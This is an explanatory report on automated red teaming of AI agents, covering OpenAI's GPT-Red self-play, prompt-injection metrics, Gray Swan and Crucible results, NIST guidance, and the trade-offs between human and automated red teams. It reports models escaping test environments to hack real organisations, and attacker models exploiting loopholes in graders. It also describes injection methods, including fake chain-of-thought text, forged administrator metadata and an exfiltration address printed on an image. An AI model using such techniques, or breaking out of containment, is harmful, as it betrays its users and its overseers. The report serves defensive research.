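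### Two rewards

Training attacker and target in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, would be simple, but it would reward the shop's assistant for refusing every email. The target therefore needs a reward for doing its job as well as for resisting the attack.

Suppose an attack email also contains an ordinary question about a parcel. With scores of 0 or 1, the rewards would be:

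| What the assistant does | Attacker's reward | Target's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the code and answers the question | 0 | 1 |
| Keeps the code but doesn't answer | 0 | 0 |
| Sends the code, whether or not it answers | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, both sides get nothing. If S is 1 when the attack succeeds, T is 1 when the target completes its ordinary task, and V is 1 when the attack obeys the rules of the test, the rewards are

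attacker's reward = V × S  
target's reward = (1 − S) × T

OpenAI typically uses asymmetric rewards of this kind for agents. It often uses symmetric rewards for direct injections, where the target's whole task is to obey an instruction, such as never revealing a PIN, and a script can check whether it did. For jailbreaks, a judge scores how close the reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. The attacker is rewarded for raising that score and the target for lowering it. A flat refusal would score low, and so be rewarded, even when a safe and useful answer was possible, so a developer using this score has to discourage overrefusal another way.

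### What GPT-Red may change

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is the largest published example of self-play for red teaming. Its threat model, the assumptions about what an attacker can see and do, is narrow. While the target works, GPT-Red can edit one tool response or a small set of unprivileged files. For example, it can replace one search result when the target searches the web, or alter a downloaded market report when the target is making slides. It can't change privileged material, such as the file in which a user keeps standing instructions for a coding agent.

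GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the original text of whatever it is about to replace. It can also try drafts on the target a limited number of times, which was more productive than independent attempts in earlier experiments. Its goals include sending simulated private data to an outsider, running untrusted code and deleting a directory.

Writing thousands of realistic tests by hand would be slow, so OpenAI converted tasks it already used to train its models' ordinary abilities into tests. A program starts one of these tasks, interrupts it at a suitable moment, and lets GPT-Red rewrite one piece of what the target is about to read.

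| The target's ordinary work | What GPT-Red may edit |
|---|---|
| Searching the web | The text of one website |
| Using connected email or calendar accounts | One email body or calendar description |
| Calling a developer's own software functions | The output of one function |
| Writing code | Selected local files or one tool response |
| Operating a computer from screenshots | One region of a page, such as an advertisement |
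| Reading retrieved documents | An image added to the results or put in place of one |

The conversion also lets the tests keep up with what the models can do, because OpenAI can turn each new kind of task it adds to its ordinary training into an attack task.

For the two kinds of task that use images, GPT-Red works with an image generator and must submit a picture. If the picture replaces a document, it must keep the facts that the target needs to answer the user. In one example, GPT-Red produced a convincing coffee shop receipt that had a web address for sending out stolen data printed among the ordinary details.

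### The seven steps of training

Each round of self-play goes as follows:

1. The program picks a task, with its conversation and files, and a target model.
2. It picks the place where the attack will go and a goal for the attacker, such as posting a secret key to an outside address. It also gives the attacker whatever information the threat model allows.
3. The attacker drafts attacks, tries them on the target and submits a final version. The program discards the trial runs.
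4. The program checks that the attack and the task are valid. An invalid attack earns the attacker 0.
5. The program inserts the final attack in the chosen place, and the target resumes its work from there.
6. The program calculates the rewards, checking both whether the attack succeeded and whether the target finished the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Step 4 is needed because an attacker model will exploit any freedom the test gives it. At the shop, a poorly designed test might let the attacker model rewrite the order software's reply to read "customer verified". The assistant would be right to trust that reply, so the shop would learn nothing about how it handles malicious emails. OpenAI uses scripts and language models to reject attacks that break the rules, including ones that are too long or don't match the format of the tool response they replace.

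Jailbreaks go through two further filters. One rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for a translation or similar change. The other rejects text that doesn't resemble a plausible user's conversation.

These checks don't catch everything. In one of OpenAI's direct injection tasks, the system prompt forbade emojis, symbols and pictograms, and an attacker model asked for the reply in Chinese. The scoring script would count the Chinese characters as a violation, although few developers would object to that reply. OpenAI says its attackers often exploit such edge cases. It later tested GPT-5.6 on a revised set of tasks with less ambiguous grading, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

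### Many targets instead of one

In early trials with a single target, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. This fits Tava's finding that updating the target delays the narrowing without preventing it. To avoid this, OpenAI trained the attacker against many models at once, chosen to be robust to different kinds of attack. An attacker trained only against the shop's assistant can learn one email that works and keep sending it. If it also trains against a second assistant that ignores technical staff and a third that never translates, it does better by finding out which one it is facing.

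To test this, OpenAI trained an early version of the attacker against nine frozen models, then tried the attacks developed for each model on the other eight. Many worked only on their intended model, which suggests that the attacker had learned to tailor them. OpenAI reports that the finished GPT-Red's attacks varied widely from one attempt to the next, but it bases this on reading them. A count of distinct successful attacks, like the one Kwon and colleagues made for their GFlowNet, would be better evidence.

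GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained against models that included OpenAI's most robust ones, up to GPT-5.5 itself. OpenAI mixed in some ordinary training tasks so that GPT-Red would stay good at following instructions and remain honest with its users. The training run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of the company's recent commercial models.

OpenAI included prompt injections written by the finished GPT-Red in GPT-5.6's training. GPT-5.6 was not one of GPT-Red's self-play partners, so the attacker did not adapt to it during training. Attacker and target still improve against each other across releases, as each more robust model becomes a harder opponent for the next attacker. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had already supplied attacks for several models, beginning with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement.

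### Separating training attacks from test attacks

A model trained on GPT-Red's attacks will do well on similar ones, so the results depend on how OpenAI separated the training material from the test material. It separated them in four ways.

OpenAI ran each attack several times against a target and ranked the attacks by how often they worked. It then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. If four attack emails succeeded 5%, 20%, 60% and 90% of the time, the model would be trained on the first two and tested on the last two. This is stricter than a random split because every test attack is more effective than any attack used in training. However, both halves come from the same attacker, so they may share patterns.

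Second, OpenAI withheld one dataset from each broad task area, such as web search, and withheld the whole area of agentic coding. Third, it had GPT-Red develop new attacks on each model in an internal copy of the public competition that Dziemian described. GPT-Red had not trained on that competition's scenarios. Finally, OpenAI replayed attacks that people had written for the competition.

### GPT-5.6's results

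On the withheld attacks, datasets and coding tasks, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the set.

In the exercise with fresh attacks, GPT-Red's success rate was below 4%. This rate and the much worse-looking result on the withheld sets measure different things. The withheld attacks included ones OpenAI had selected for their strength. In the exercise, GPT-Red was searching for attacks, and its success rate is per attempt, counting every query it made to the target, as OpenAI explained in an August update.

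TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the success rates for indirect injection as 3.77% for Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, and 3.32% and 2.94% for the cheaper Terra and Luna. For direct injection, Sol's rate was only about 0.05%. If every indirect attempt against Sol had the same independent 3.77% chance, an attacker would have a 54% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. This is a rough estimate because real scenarios vary in difficulty, but The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* makes the same point about hundreds or thousands of attempts. However, OpenAI tested the model without the additional safeguards in its products, which would stop some of these attacks.

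None of the human-written attacks from the competition worked on GPT-5.6. The judge recorded one success, but a person who read the reply found that this was an error. The attacks were fixed in advance, and their writers never had a chance to study GPT-5.6.

The largest improvement was against a type of direct injection that OpenAI calls "fake chain-of-thought". A model such as GPT-5.6 writes working notes, its chain of thought, before it answers. The attack imitates the style of those notes, so the model treats the attacker's reasoning as its own and acts on it. At the shop, an email might contain what looks like the assistant's own conclusion that company policy requires it to send the settings. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

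In that comparison, GPT-5.1 had learned to prioritize a developer's instructions over a user's, but had not trained on attacks from a strong automated attacker. The models also changed in many other ways over the several releases the comparison spans. OpenAI did not publish results for a GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the gain came from them. The controlled comparison of frozen and learning attackers supports the method, but it used a smaller target and only direct injections.

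OpenAI also tested for overrefusal, using tasks designed to detect it. It reports that GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities were unaffected and that the gains came from better resistance to malicious instructions, not from refusing legitimate requests. The announcement gives no figures to support these claims.

### Trials on working agents

A test environment can differ from a real product in ways its designers overlooked. The trial of GPT-Red against Vendy, the vending machine agent in OpenAI's office, is useful because the attacker had incomplete knowledge of the system. Vendy, which comes from the company Andon Labs, chats with customers on Slack, tracks stock and orders products within a budget. GPT-Red changed prices and cancelled a customer's order. OpenAI found that the winning attack included invented metadata (details attached to a message) that made it appear to come from a trusted administrator.

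The fault is similar to the shop's. Vendy identified speakers from text alone, and an outsider could write that text. Better training might make the model more likely to reject false claims of identity, but the software could also check the sender's identity and allow only real administrators to change prices. The trial shows that an attack developed in simulation can work on a live system, but it involved only one agent and three goals, so it doesn't show how often such attacks work.

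In a second trial, GPT-Red tried to extract private data from a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini in ten scenarios. It could work through them in any order and use what it learned in one scenario in later ones. OpenAI ran GPT-Red three times and compared it with a version of GPT-5.5 that had the same tools but no training as an attacker. The two made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red continued to find successful attacks. Training therefore seems to have helped most on the harder scenarios.

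### The limits of GPT-Red

OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-Red has had less training on images, on attacks that unfold over several turns, and on jailbreaks. Consistent with this, GPT-5.6 Sol was much better than GPT-5.5 at resisting prompt injections but did about as well as GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's test with jailbreaks that adapt over a conversation. OpenAI called those jailbreak results "directional rather than definitive" because it was still revising the test. The prompt injection results are therefore not good evidence that a chatbot will resist users who try to coax dangerous advice out of it.

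Each attack in these tests also appears in only one message or location. A real attacker could send the shop three emails over a week, or put matching false information in a review and an order note, and the assistant might believe one because the other agrees with it.

The most serious limitation is that OpenAI built the attacker, trained the target on its attacks, designed the tasks and published the scores. Even if the company is honest, a kind of attack that nobody there thought of may be missing from both the training and the tests.

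### GPT-6 and an outside test

OpenAI continued the method with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes results from Gray Swan, a company that develops automated red-teaming tools and runs attack competitions. Gray Swan's benchmark has 1,810 attacks selected from its competitions earlier in the year, covering coding, computer use and other tools.

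| Test | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection, success per attempt | OpenAI, with GPT-Red | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Indirect injection, success per attempt | OpenAI, with GPT-Red | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Indirect injection, at least one success in 15 attempts | Gray Swan | 27.0% | 8.5% |

Indirect attacks became about 18 times less successful by OpenAI's measure and about three times less successful by Gray Swan's. Part of this difference comes from how the two counted successes. If OpenAI's attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would have fallen from about 44% to 3%, which is still a fourteenfold fall.

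The rest probably has something to do with Astra's familiarity with OpenAI's own attackers, which it, like GPT-5.6, had trained against. Once a target has learned to resist a particular attacker, that attacker is no longer much use for training the target or for measuring its robustness. Gray Swan's attacks came from elsewhere, so its figure is the better guide to what an unfamiliar attacker might achieve. That figure has weaknesses too, since the attacks were a fixed set, Astra's score came from a version with safeguards enabled, and OpenAI published the results itself.

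Other developers have reported low attack success rates on a Gray Swan benchmark. After 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5 and 2.8% against Fable 5, according to The Decoder. If the attacks and settings were comparable, these models were harder to hijack than Astra, so a very large self-play run does not guarantee the lowest rate.

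Astra also did better against jailbreaks, where GPT-5.6 had not improved. In OpenAI's test with a fixed set of jailbreaks, half the prompts came from an attacker model that had supplied no training data. In its conversational test, the attackers were quite different from those used in training, and Astra still improved on earlier models. OpenAI regards this as promising evidence that the robustness generalises.

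The same document shows how quickly fixed tests become too easy. OpenAI has retired two older sets of prompt injections because recent models resist nearly all of them. On one set, which hides instructions in connected accounts, scores rose from 64.9% for GPT-5.1 to 97.1% for GPT-5.2 and 100% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI has released more GPT-6 models since Astra, so the document's GPT-6 figures describe only the first of the series.

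### Smaller systems, and a judge that also learns

Researchers had tried self-play on smaller models before GPT-Red, which was trained at a scale few organisations could afford. OpenAI lists *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) among the closest earlier work. In that system, one model alternates between writing attacks and answering them in a zero-sum game. Liu and colleagues show that if training reached an equilibrium, where neither role could do better by changing its behaviour alone, the target would answer every attack safely. This describes the goal of self-play, but it doesn't guarantee that a real training run, which is finite and relies on an imperfect judge, will reach it.

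In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-Cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) train separate attacker and target models. They drop the zero-sum rule for much the same reason as OpenAI. Their judge picks the better of two replies instead of scoring each one, which may make it harder for the models to exploit quirks in the scoring.

In both systems the judge stays fixed while the other models learn. This is a weakness because, as the attacker improves, its prompts and the target's replies become stranger, and some are unlike anything in the judge's training. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the judge as well, updating the attacker, then the target, then the judge, in a repeating cycle. The experiments used open Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and started from 1,800 prompts, made by combining 200 harmful requests with nine ways of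 disguising them.

The attacker earns reward for succeeding against several different models and for keeping the meaning of the original request, so that it can't succeed by asking for something harmless. It loses reward when an attack resembles its own earlier successes in wording or meaning. Tan and colleagues adapted this penalty from the novelty rewards of Hong and colleagues.

The target gets −1 for an unsafe reply, 0 for a bare refusal and 1 for a safe and useful reply. If someone asks the shop's assistant for its settings to fix a fault in the parcel notices, a refusal would earn 0, while an offer to report the fault to the shop's staff would earn 1. The target therefore scores lower than it could have whenever it refuses without helping, even if the request was malicious.

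This scheme depends on a judge that can tell a refusal from useful guidance. The judge learns from the votes of models outside the game, several voting on whether each reply is safe and others on whether it is useful. Without an outside check like this, the attacker, target and judge could drift together as they learn, with the judge approving replies that no person would consider safe.

After 16 cycles, the largest attacker's success rate had risen from 22% to 68% against Qwen3-8B, and from 13% to 32% against a version of that model trained by DeepSeek. GPT-5.2 classified the attacks as successful or not, so the measured success did not rely on the judge used in training. Over ten cycles, the success rate of JailbreakBench attacks against the largest target fell from 31.5% to 4.6%. The target's scores in reasoning, coding and following instructions stayed within about one percentage point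 of the original model's.

The evidence that the target became safer is weaker than it looks from these numbers, because the safety tests were public benchmarks with fixed prompts, and the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also done well on fixed tests. The evidence that the judge improved has a similar weakness. Its accuracy rose on a set of 3,000 examples, but Tan and colleagues had kept only examples on which two automated labelling methods agreed, which removed many of the difficult cases that a better judge is supposed to handle.

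### Keeping a strong attacker under control

A strong attacker model would also be useful to criminals. OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally, so that customers benefit from the training without gaining access to the attacker. Someone who stole its weights could use it against agents that OpenAI has never tested, since GPT-Red broke Vendy without full knowledge of how Vendy worked.

A developer can keep its attacker model secret more easily than the techniques the model finds. Another research group discovered fake chain-of-thought attacks at about the same time as OpenAI. Tan and colleagues have published their code, and their attackers are small enough for many organisations to train. A developer should expect others to find the same attacks eventually, and fix the faults before they do.

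The attacker model can also cause damage even if nobody steals it. GPT-Red can write and run programs, and its training rewards it for getting round restrictions. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) recounts that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all reported that models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. An attacker model meant to break into a copy of a shop could do a lot of harm if it reached the real shop.

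In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA responded to such incidents with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Its ten practices are voluntary and are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

They introduce the term "SI control incident" (SI is the new official name for AI) to mean an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break the operator's rules or security measures. A footnote excludes actions caused by an adversarial prompt injection, because the agent was then following somebody's instructions. Vendy's price cuts are therefore not a control incident if GPT-Red hijacks Vendy as part of an approved test, but it would be one if GPT-Red attacked a neighbouring company's vending machine on its own initiative.

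The first practice covers technical controls. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend giving agents only the access they need, telling them clearly what is in scope, and running them on single-use machines. Network connections should go through a monitored gateway, if possible only to a short list of approved addresses. Operators should block channels through which an agent could copy model weights, and have a quick way to stop the agent. They should also assume that agents will often find and exploit any mistakes in the set-up. This is a safe assumption for an attacker model, which has learned to find such mistakes.

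One recommendation directly about automated red teaming is that organisations should use both people and AI systems to test their control measures before relying on them, but should use AI systems only where actions outside the agreed scope could not harm critical systems. The shop could run an attacker model against a disconnected copy of its email assistant, filled with invented customers. A hospital should not run the same test on a network that also connects patients' monitors, even if it clearly instructs the attacker to leave them alone.

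OpenAI adopted some similar measures for Astra after its own agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. It encrypts the saved versions of the model, restricts access to them, monitors all tool use, and alerts staff who can stop the work. Such monitoring depends heavily on other AI models. The president of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, told Congress that companies rely almost entirely on AI to watch their agents during tests because there is too much data for people to read. Johnson reports that the agencies caution against relying on AI monitors alone and want companies to work with independent auditors. If a company halts an agent, it should verify and strengthen the containment before restarting it, and executives who know the risks should take part in the decision to restart.

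## Whether an attacker model can stand in for a human red team

A company with an attacker like GPT-Red might wonder why it should also pay people to attack its products. The argument for replacing them has four premises:

1. An attacker model finds at least as many faults as people do.
2. It costs less.
3. It covers a wider range of faults.
4. It serves the purposes for which guidance such as the NIST profile recommends red teaming.

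The evidence for the first premise is now strong for one part of the job, writing attacks that pursue a goal somebody has already chosen. The other three premises hold for only some tests.

### People and models on the same scenarios

The most direct comparison uses scenarios from the public competition mentioned earlier, which ran for three weeks in late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and that 8,648 of their attempts, about 3.2%, succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

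Each scenario gave the participant a conversation in progress, one place to insert text and a harmful action to bring about. In one, the participant had to get an assistant checking a user's email to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Most scenarios also required the assistant's final reply to hide what had happened, since a user who sees nothing odd is unlikely to investigate.

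OpenAI took scenarios from this competition, removed the human-written attacks, and had two models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red, write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 had about the same average success rate as the human participants when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and did much better when it could test drafts on the target. GPT-Red had the highest success rate, well above that of the human participants, and it also beat GPT-5.5 when both made the same number of test queries.

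GPT-Red had some advantages over the participants. The competition organisers disguised the models' names, so participants did not know which one they were attacking, and GPT-5.1 joined only for the last wave. GPT-Red had trained against a range of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's testing tool can also return the target's working record and word probabilities, whereas participants saw how the agent responded. A developer testing its own model would have the same advantages, so they don't weaken the case for using GPT-Red there, but they make the result poor evidence that GPT-Red is a more skilled attacker than a person with equal access.

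The average participant is also the wrong standard for a company that can choose whom to hire. According to Dziemian and colleagues, a small number of skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. One of them wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel. These attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

Nasr and colleagues found that human participants outperformed an automated search, and they call human red-teamers the most effective source of attacks tailored to a defence. Their participants produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching, two of the defences that had looked strong against fixed attacks. But this comparison pools the efforts of more than 500 people and predates GPT-Red by nine months.

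Nasr and colleagues also give a historical reason to expect people to do well. In computer security, people devise most of the best attacks, with help from software, except where the problem is a simple search, such as guessing passwords. In image recognition, programs that need little computing power easily beat people at finding pictures that a classifier would get wrong. In 2025, attacks on language models looked more like the security case. GPT-Red's results suggest that once the goal and the place for the attack are fixed, writing the text has become more like a search, which favours automated attackers.

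### The part of the job that the comparison leaves out

Before either side wrote an attack, the organisers chose which products to imitate, where an outsider could plausibly insert text and what would harm the user. They also decided that concealment mattered, though other tests of agents had neglected it. An attacker model that starts with a finished scenario relies on people having already made these decisions.

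OpenAI similarly cautions in a footnote that its result does not mean GPT-Red is universally better than human red-teamers, because people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that the model would not generate.

GPT-Red's best-known technique, the fake chain-of-thought attack, doesn't settle whether an attacker model can replace a human red team. OpenAI describes the technique as its attacker's discovery, but people were already using the idea in the 2025 competition. Dziemian and colleagues had language models sort the human attacks into 27 strategies, and this one had the highest success rate, at 4.3% of 13,878 entries. GPT-Red's versions may be more elaborate, and a model that works out an effective technique for itself is impressive. But finding a class of attack that hundreds of people had missed would be stronger evidence that GPT-Red can replace them.

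An attacker model is well suited to testing whether an email can get the online shop's assistant to reveal the discount code, but working out what could go wrong if the assistant handles refunds requires somebody to think about the business. A model can suggest problems, and a good one may suggest many, but OpenAI's comparison did not test that ability.

### Manual and automated attempts on Crucible

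An earlier study, *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), compared people who worked by hand with people who used software. It analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 puzzles from Crucible, a website where visitors try to get a protected language model to reveal a secret. The researchers work for Dreadnode, the security company that runs Crucible.

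A case here is one user's work on one puzzle. Users who worked entirely by hand solved the puzzle in 47.6% of cases, compared with 69.5% for users who automated at least some of their attempts. The second figure combines 160 fully automated cases, of which 76.9% succeeded, and 187 mixed cases, of which 63.1% succeeded.

These figures are weak evidence about attacker models. "Automated" means that the requests looked as if they came from a program, which might only have tried variations on a phrase. Mulla and colleagues began by labelling any session with more than 1,000 requests automated and any session with ten or fewer manual, so someone who lost interest after three attempts counted as a failure of the manual approach.

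Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8. Across the whole site, 1.97% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt independently had that chance, a session of 8 attempts would succeed about 15% of the time and one of 472 almost always. The number of attempts alone could therefore produce a larger gap than the one in the study. Persistence is still an advantage. In one automated session, the program tried 614 variations on a database request, which few people would have done, before a misspelled table name got the model to reveal the hidden data.

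A person can sometimes succeed in fewer attempts. In a manual session on another puzzle, the user got the secret on the twelfth attempt by pretending to play a riddle game. Successful manual users also took less time, with a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 minutes for automated ones. Mulla and colleagues warn that selection affects this comparison, because people have more reason to automate harder puzzles than ones they can solve by hand in two minutes.

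The results also varied by puzzle, and automation was not always the better choice even within this narrow kind of test. On "deeptweak", 56% of the users who automated succeeded and none of the others did. On "extractor", the puzzle with the most users, manual work had a slightly higher success rate, at 33% to 27%.

### The cost of a useful finding

As NIST remarks, AI-led red teaming can plausibly be more cost effective than human red-teamers alone. The competition's prizes were about $4.63 per successful attack, not counting the cost of staff, software and the models under attack. AutoRISE, the coding agent that rewrites its own attack program, produced 400 successful prompts for $116, or 29 cents each. The gap is large, although the targets and rules were different.

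An attacker model can be cheap per attack but expensive per fault found. Suppose it gives the shop 1,000 successful emails at 30 cents each, and they all exploit the same three faults. If an employee on $30 an hour spends two minutes checking each email, the total is about $1,300, or $433 per fault. A specialist who charges $1,000 and finds ten faults costs $100 per fault. The shop could lower the model's cost per fault by grouping similar emails with software before anyone reads them, but somebody would still have to check the groups.

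Only large developers can afford to train an attacker on the scale of GPT-Red. OpenAI can spread the cost over many tests and releases, but the shop would have to use someone else's attacker.

Good cost figures for either approach are scarce. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* examined six exercises from 2022 and 2023 and found that none of the organisers published the full cost. Some reported what they paid crowdworkers, but not what they spent on experts or language models. The case for an attacker model is strongest for repeated tests. Once the shop has written its goals and checks, the model can search for new attacks after every change to the prompt, which would be expensive with a human team.

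Human testing costs money and can also harm the testers. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares red teaming to content moderation, in which people read harmful material on websites and remove it. Both jobs can expose workers to a great deal of abuse. In MS-2.6-001, NIST suggests assessing the effects on the health and wellbeing of people exposed to such material. An attacker model that writes and sorts the worst examples could spare testers much of this exposure, even if it saved no money.

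### Volume and variety

An attacker model can send more prompts than people can, in more combinations. People also narrow their search when rushed. Crowdworkers in the exercises that *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* examined often had only 30 to 50 minutes for a task, and they tended to choose subjects on which the model was easy to provoke, so harder risks may have gone completely untested. Replacing an attacker model that repeats itself with rushed crowdworkers would not necessarily improve coverage.

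But an attacker model's goals and judge limit what it can find. The classifier that judged replies in DeepMind's 2022 experiment learned from an existing collection of offensive conversations, so the attacker succeeded only when it drew out the kinds of offence in that collection. Even so, the model and the people exposed different faults, as NIST suggests they may, which is a reason to use both.

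Some critics think that sending prompts to a chatbot is too narrow, whether a person or a model writes them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* defines red teaming as a critical thinking exercise that goes beyond "manual or automated testing by technical people". In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) drew on 26 interviews and observation of three public events. They want red teams to examine the organisation that builds a model and the society that uses it. They point to research on how ordinary working routines contributed to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

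Suppose the shop's assistant drafts refunds that an employee must approve, and on a busy Monday the employee approves 200 without reading any. Tests by an attacker model that can only send emails may show that bad refunds go through, but they can't show why. A person who spends a morning in the office would quickly notice that the employee isn't reading the drafts.

Defenders of automation can fairly reply that this criticism also applies to most human red teams, which only write prompts. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which describes work at Microsoft, says red teaming should go beyond benchmarks for models and imitate real attacks on complete systems. An attacker model with access to more of the system could do some of this, but it's easier to ask a human tester to interview the staff than to give an attacker model access to every routine that might matter.

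### What NIST asks of a red team

The fourth premise depends on what the test is for. MS-2.7-007 calls for red teaming to assess resilience to attacks such as prompt injection. A model can do this well, since a leaked password is a leak whether a person or a program obtained it. MS-1.1-006 instead calls for organisations to seek "active and direct feedback from affected communities", through red teaming or other means, to make the system's outputs fairer. A model can't give that feedback.

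The profile is not entirely clear about AI-led red teaming. MS-1.1-008 calls red teaming a structured human feedback exercise, but the appendix allows generative AI to lead one in combination with people. The most sensible reading is that a model may write the attacks, but people must still provide some feedback. NIST's later ARIA 0.1 pilot fits this reading, since people supplied the judgements.

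The quality of the results is related to the team's background and expertise, according to the appendix. NIST wants testers to show expertise in the subject and awareness of the social and cultural setting, and it recommends teams that are diverse in demographics and disciplines. It adds in MS-1.3-002 that organisations should consult people who know the setting or represent the populations involved.

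A model can partly meet the first of these conditions, because current models know a great deal about medicine, law and fraud. NIST asks a team to demonstrate its expertise, and the shop could test an attacker model by hiding several known faults in a practice copy and seeing which ones the model finds. If a refund fraud investigator chose the faults, the result would be some evidence of how well the model understands refund fraud.

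Knowledge of the setting is harder to supply. The investigator may know that the shop's warehouse doesn't weigh parcels, so staff can't disprove a claim that a box arrived empty. A general-purpose model would not have this information unless somebody provided it. The investigator can do so in one sentence, and the model could then write hundreds of convincing claims, but the test might never have covered this fraud without the investigator.

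When a person sets the goals and a model writes the attacks, the test is clearly the human and AI type in NIST's appendix. It also draws on human expertise if the investigator chooses the goals and reads the surprising replies, but not if an engineer copies ten goals from a public list and reads only the final percentage, because the engineer supplies no knowledge of the setting. The record of instructions that MS-2.8-002 recommends would help a reader tell these cases apart, provided that it includes who chose the goals and why.

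### A developer's attacker and its own models

Under MS-1.3-003, organisations should verify that the people conducting such an exercise are "not directly involved in system development tasks for the same GAI model". An employee from another team would qualify, because the wider subcategory allows internal experts who were not front-line developers.

GPT-Red is a difficult case. It started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and practised on OpenAI's earlier models, so OpenAI could argue that a test of GPT-5.6 involves a different model. But OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so GPT-Red was one of the tools used to develop it. OpenAI also describes the training and the testing as parts of one project. If the same people did both, the test would fail the condition. Calling the attacker autonomous would not change that, because people still chose its goals, its rules and which results to publish.

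If OpenAI had kept GPT-Red's attacks out of the training and given the attacker to a separate team, it would have satisfied the wording of MS-1.3-003, but the attacker and target would still be closely related. NIST warns elsewhere in the profile that when many organisations rely on the same model, their systems can fail in the same way. A closely related attacker and target could similarly share gaps. For example, if neither model learned much about scams in a particular language, the attacker might not try one and the target might not recognise it. An attacker from another developer would reduce this risk, though models trained on similar data could still share some gaps.

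Human testers don't guarantee independence either. AI companies helped to design and sponsor the 2025 competition, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were among the targets, co-wrote the paper by Dziemian and colleagues. The organisers hid the models' names from participants and gave the full set of attacks to the British and American government institutes, while each company received data on its own models and the open ones. These precautions did more for the competition's credibility than the use of 464 human attackers did.

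*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* also warns that internal teams may never recommend blocking a release because their employer wants to sell the product. Outside teams are freer to recommend it but often lack the power to block the release. The review cites a survey of people at leading AI laboratories, in which 98% agreed that laboratories should commission outside red teams before deploying powerful models. An attacker model isn't subject to pressure from an employer, but its owner still decides whether to act on the results.

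### A model that imitates members of an affected group

A shop could tell an attacker model to write to its AI assistant as an elderly customer, a wheelchair user or someone whose first language is Turkish. This costs little and could reveal real faults. If the assistant refuses a refund because it misunderstands the grammar of an email, the shop should fix that whether a person or a model wrote it.

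Ten personas from one model are a poor substitute for ten people with different lives. The model builds each persona from its training data, which may contain more stereotypes about a group than writing by its members. NIST notes that unrepresentative training data can make a system perform worse for some groups and languages, and this would apply to an attacker model too. Its imitations would therefore tend to be least realistic for the groups that the target is most likely to serve badly, so finding no failures for those groups would be very weak evidence that the target serves them well.

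A model playing a customer may also misjudge the assistant's replies. The assistant might answer a wheelchair user's complaint politely, offer a voucher and suggest asking a friend to collect the parcel next time. The model could rate this as helpful, while a real customer might find the last suggestion insulting or explain that the shop's collection point has stairs. NIST values members of the public for the "lived experiences and perspectives" they bring to a test, which a model imitating a customer doesn't have. The shop can use personas to prepare and extend a test with real customers, but it shouldn't count them as consultation under MS-1.3-002.

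### What members of the public can contribute

Public participation has its own weaknesses. Volunteers may not represent the people a system affects, and many exercises treat them mainly as a cheap source of attacks. Singh and colleagues ask whether the public is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". They object that public events usually let people test only systems companies have already built, which gives participants no direct influence on systems still in development.

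The shop's customers might say that they don't want an AI assistant to decide complaints about faulty heaters, because a wrong answer could start a fire. Attacks on the assistant wouldn't reveal this objection to what the shop plans to build, whether they came from an attacker model or from a customer paid only to write attack emails. The shop would have to ask customers early enough to change the design.

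Singh and colleagues also see public events as education. People who make a chatbot fail learn to use such systems more carefully. An automated test doesn't teach the public anything unless somebody explains the results, so an organiser who wants to educate people can't replace the participants with a model.

People are not the better choice for every test. A public event, for example, would be a slow and unreliable way to check whether last night's software update reopened a known kind of leak. The strongest arguments for public participation concern whose interests a test should protect and what should count as harm.

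### Mixed teams

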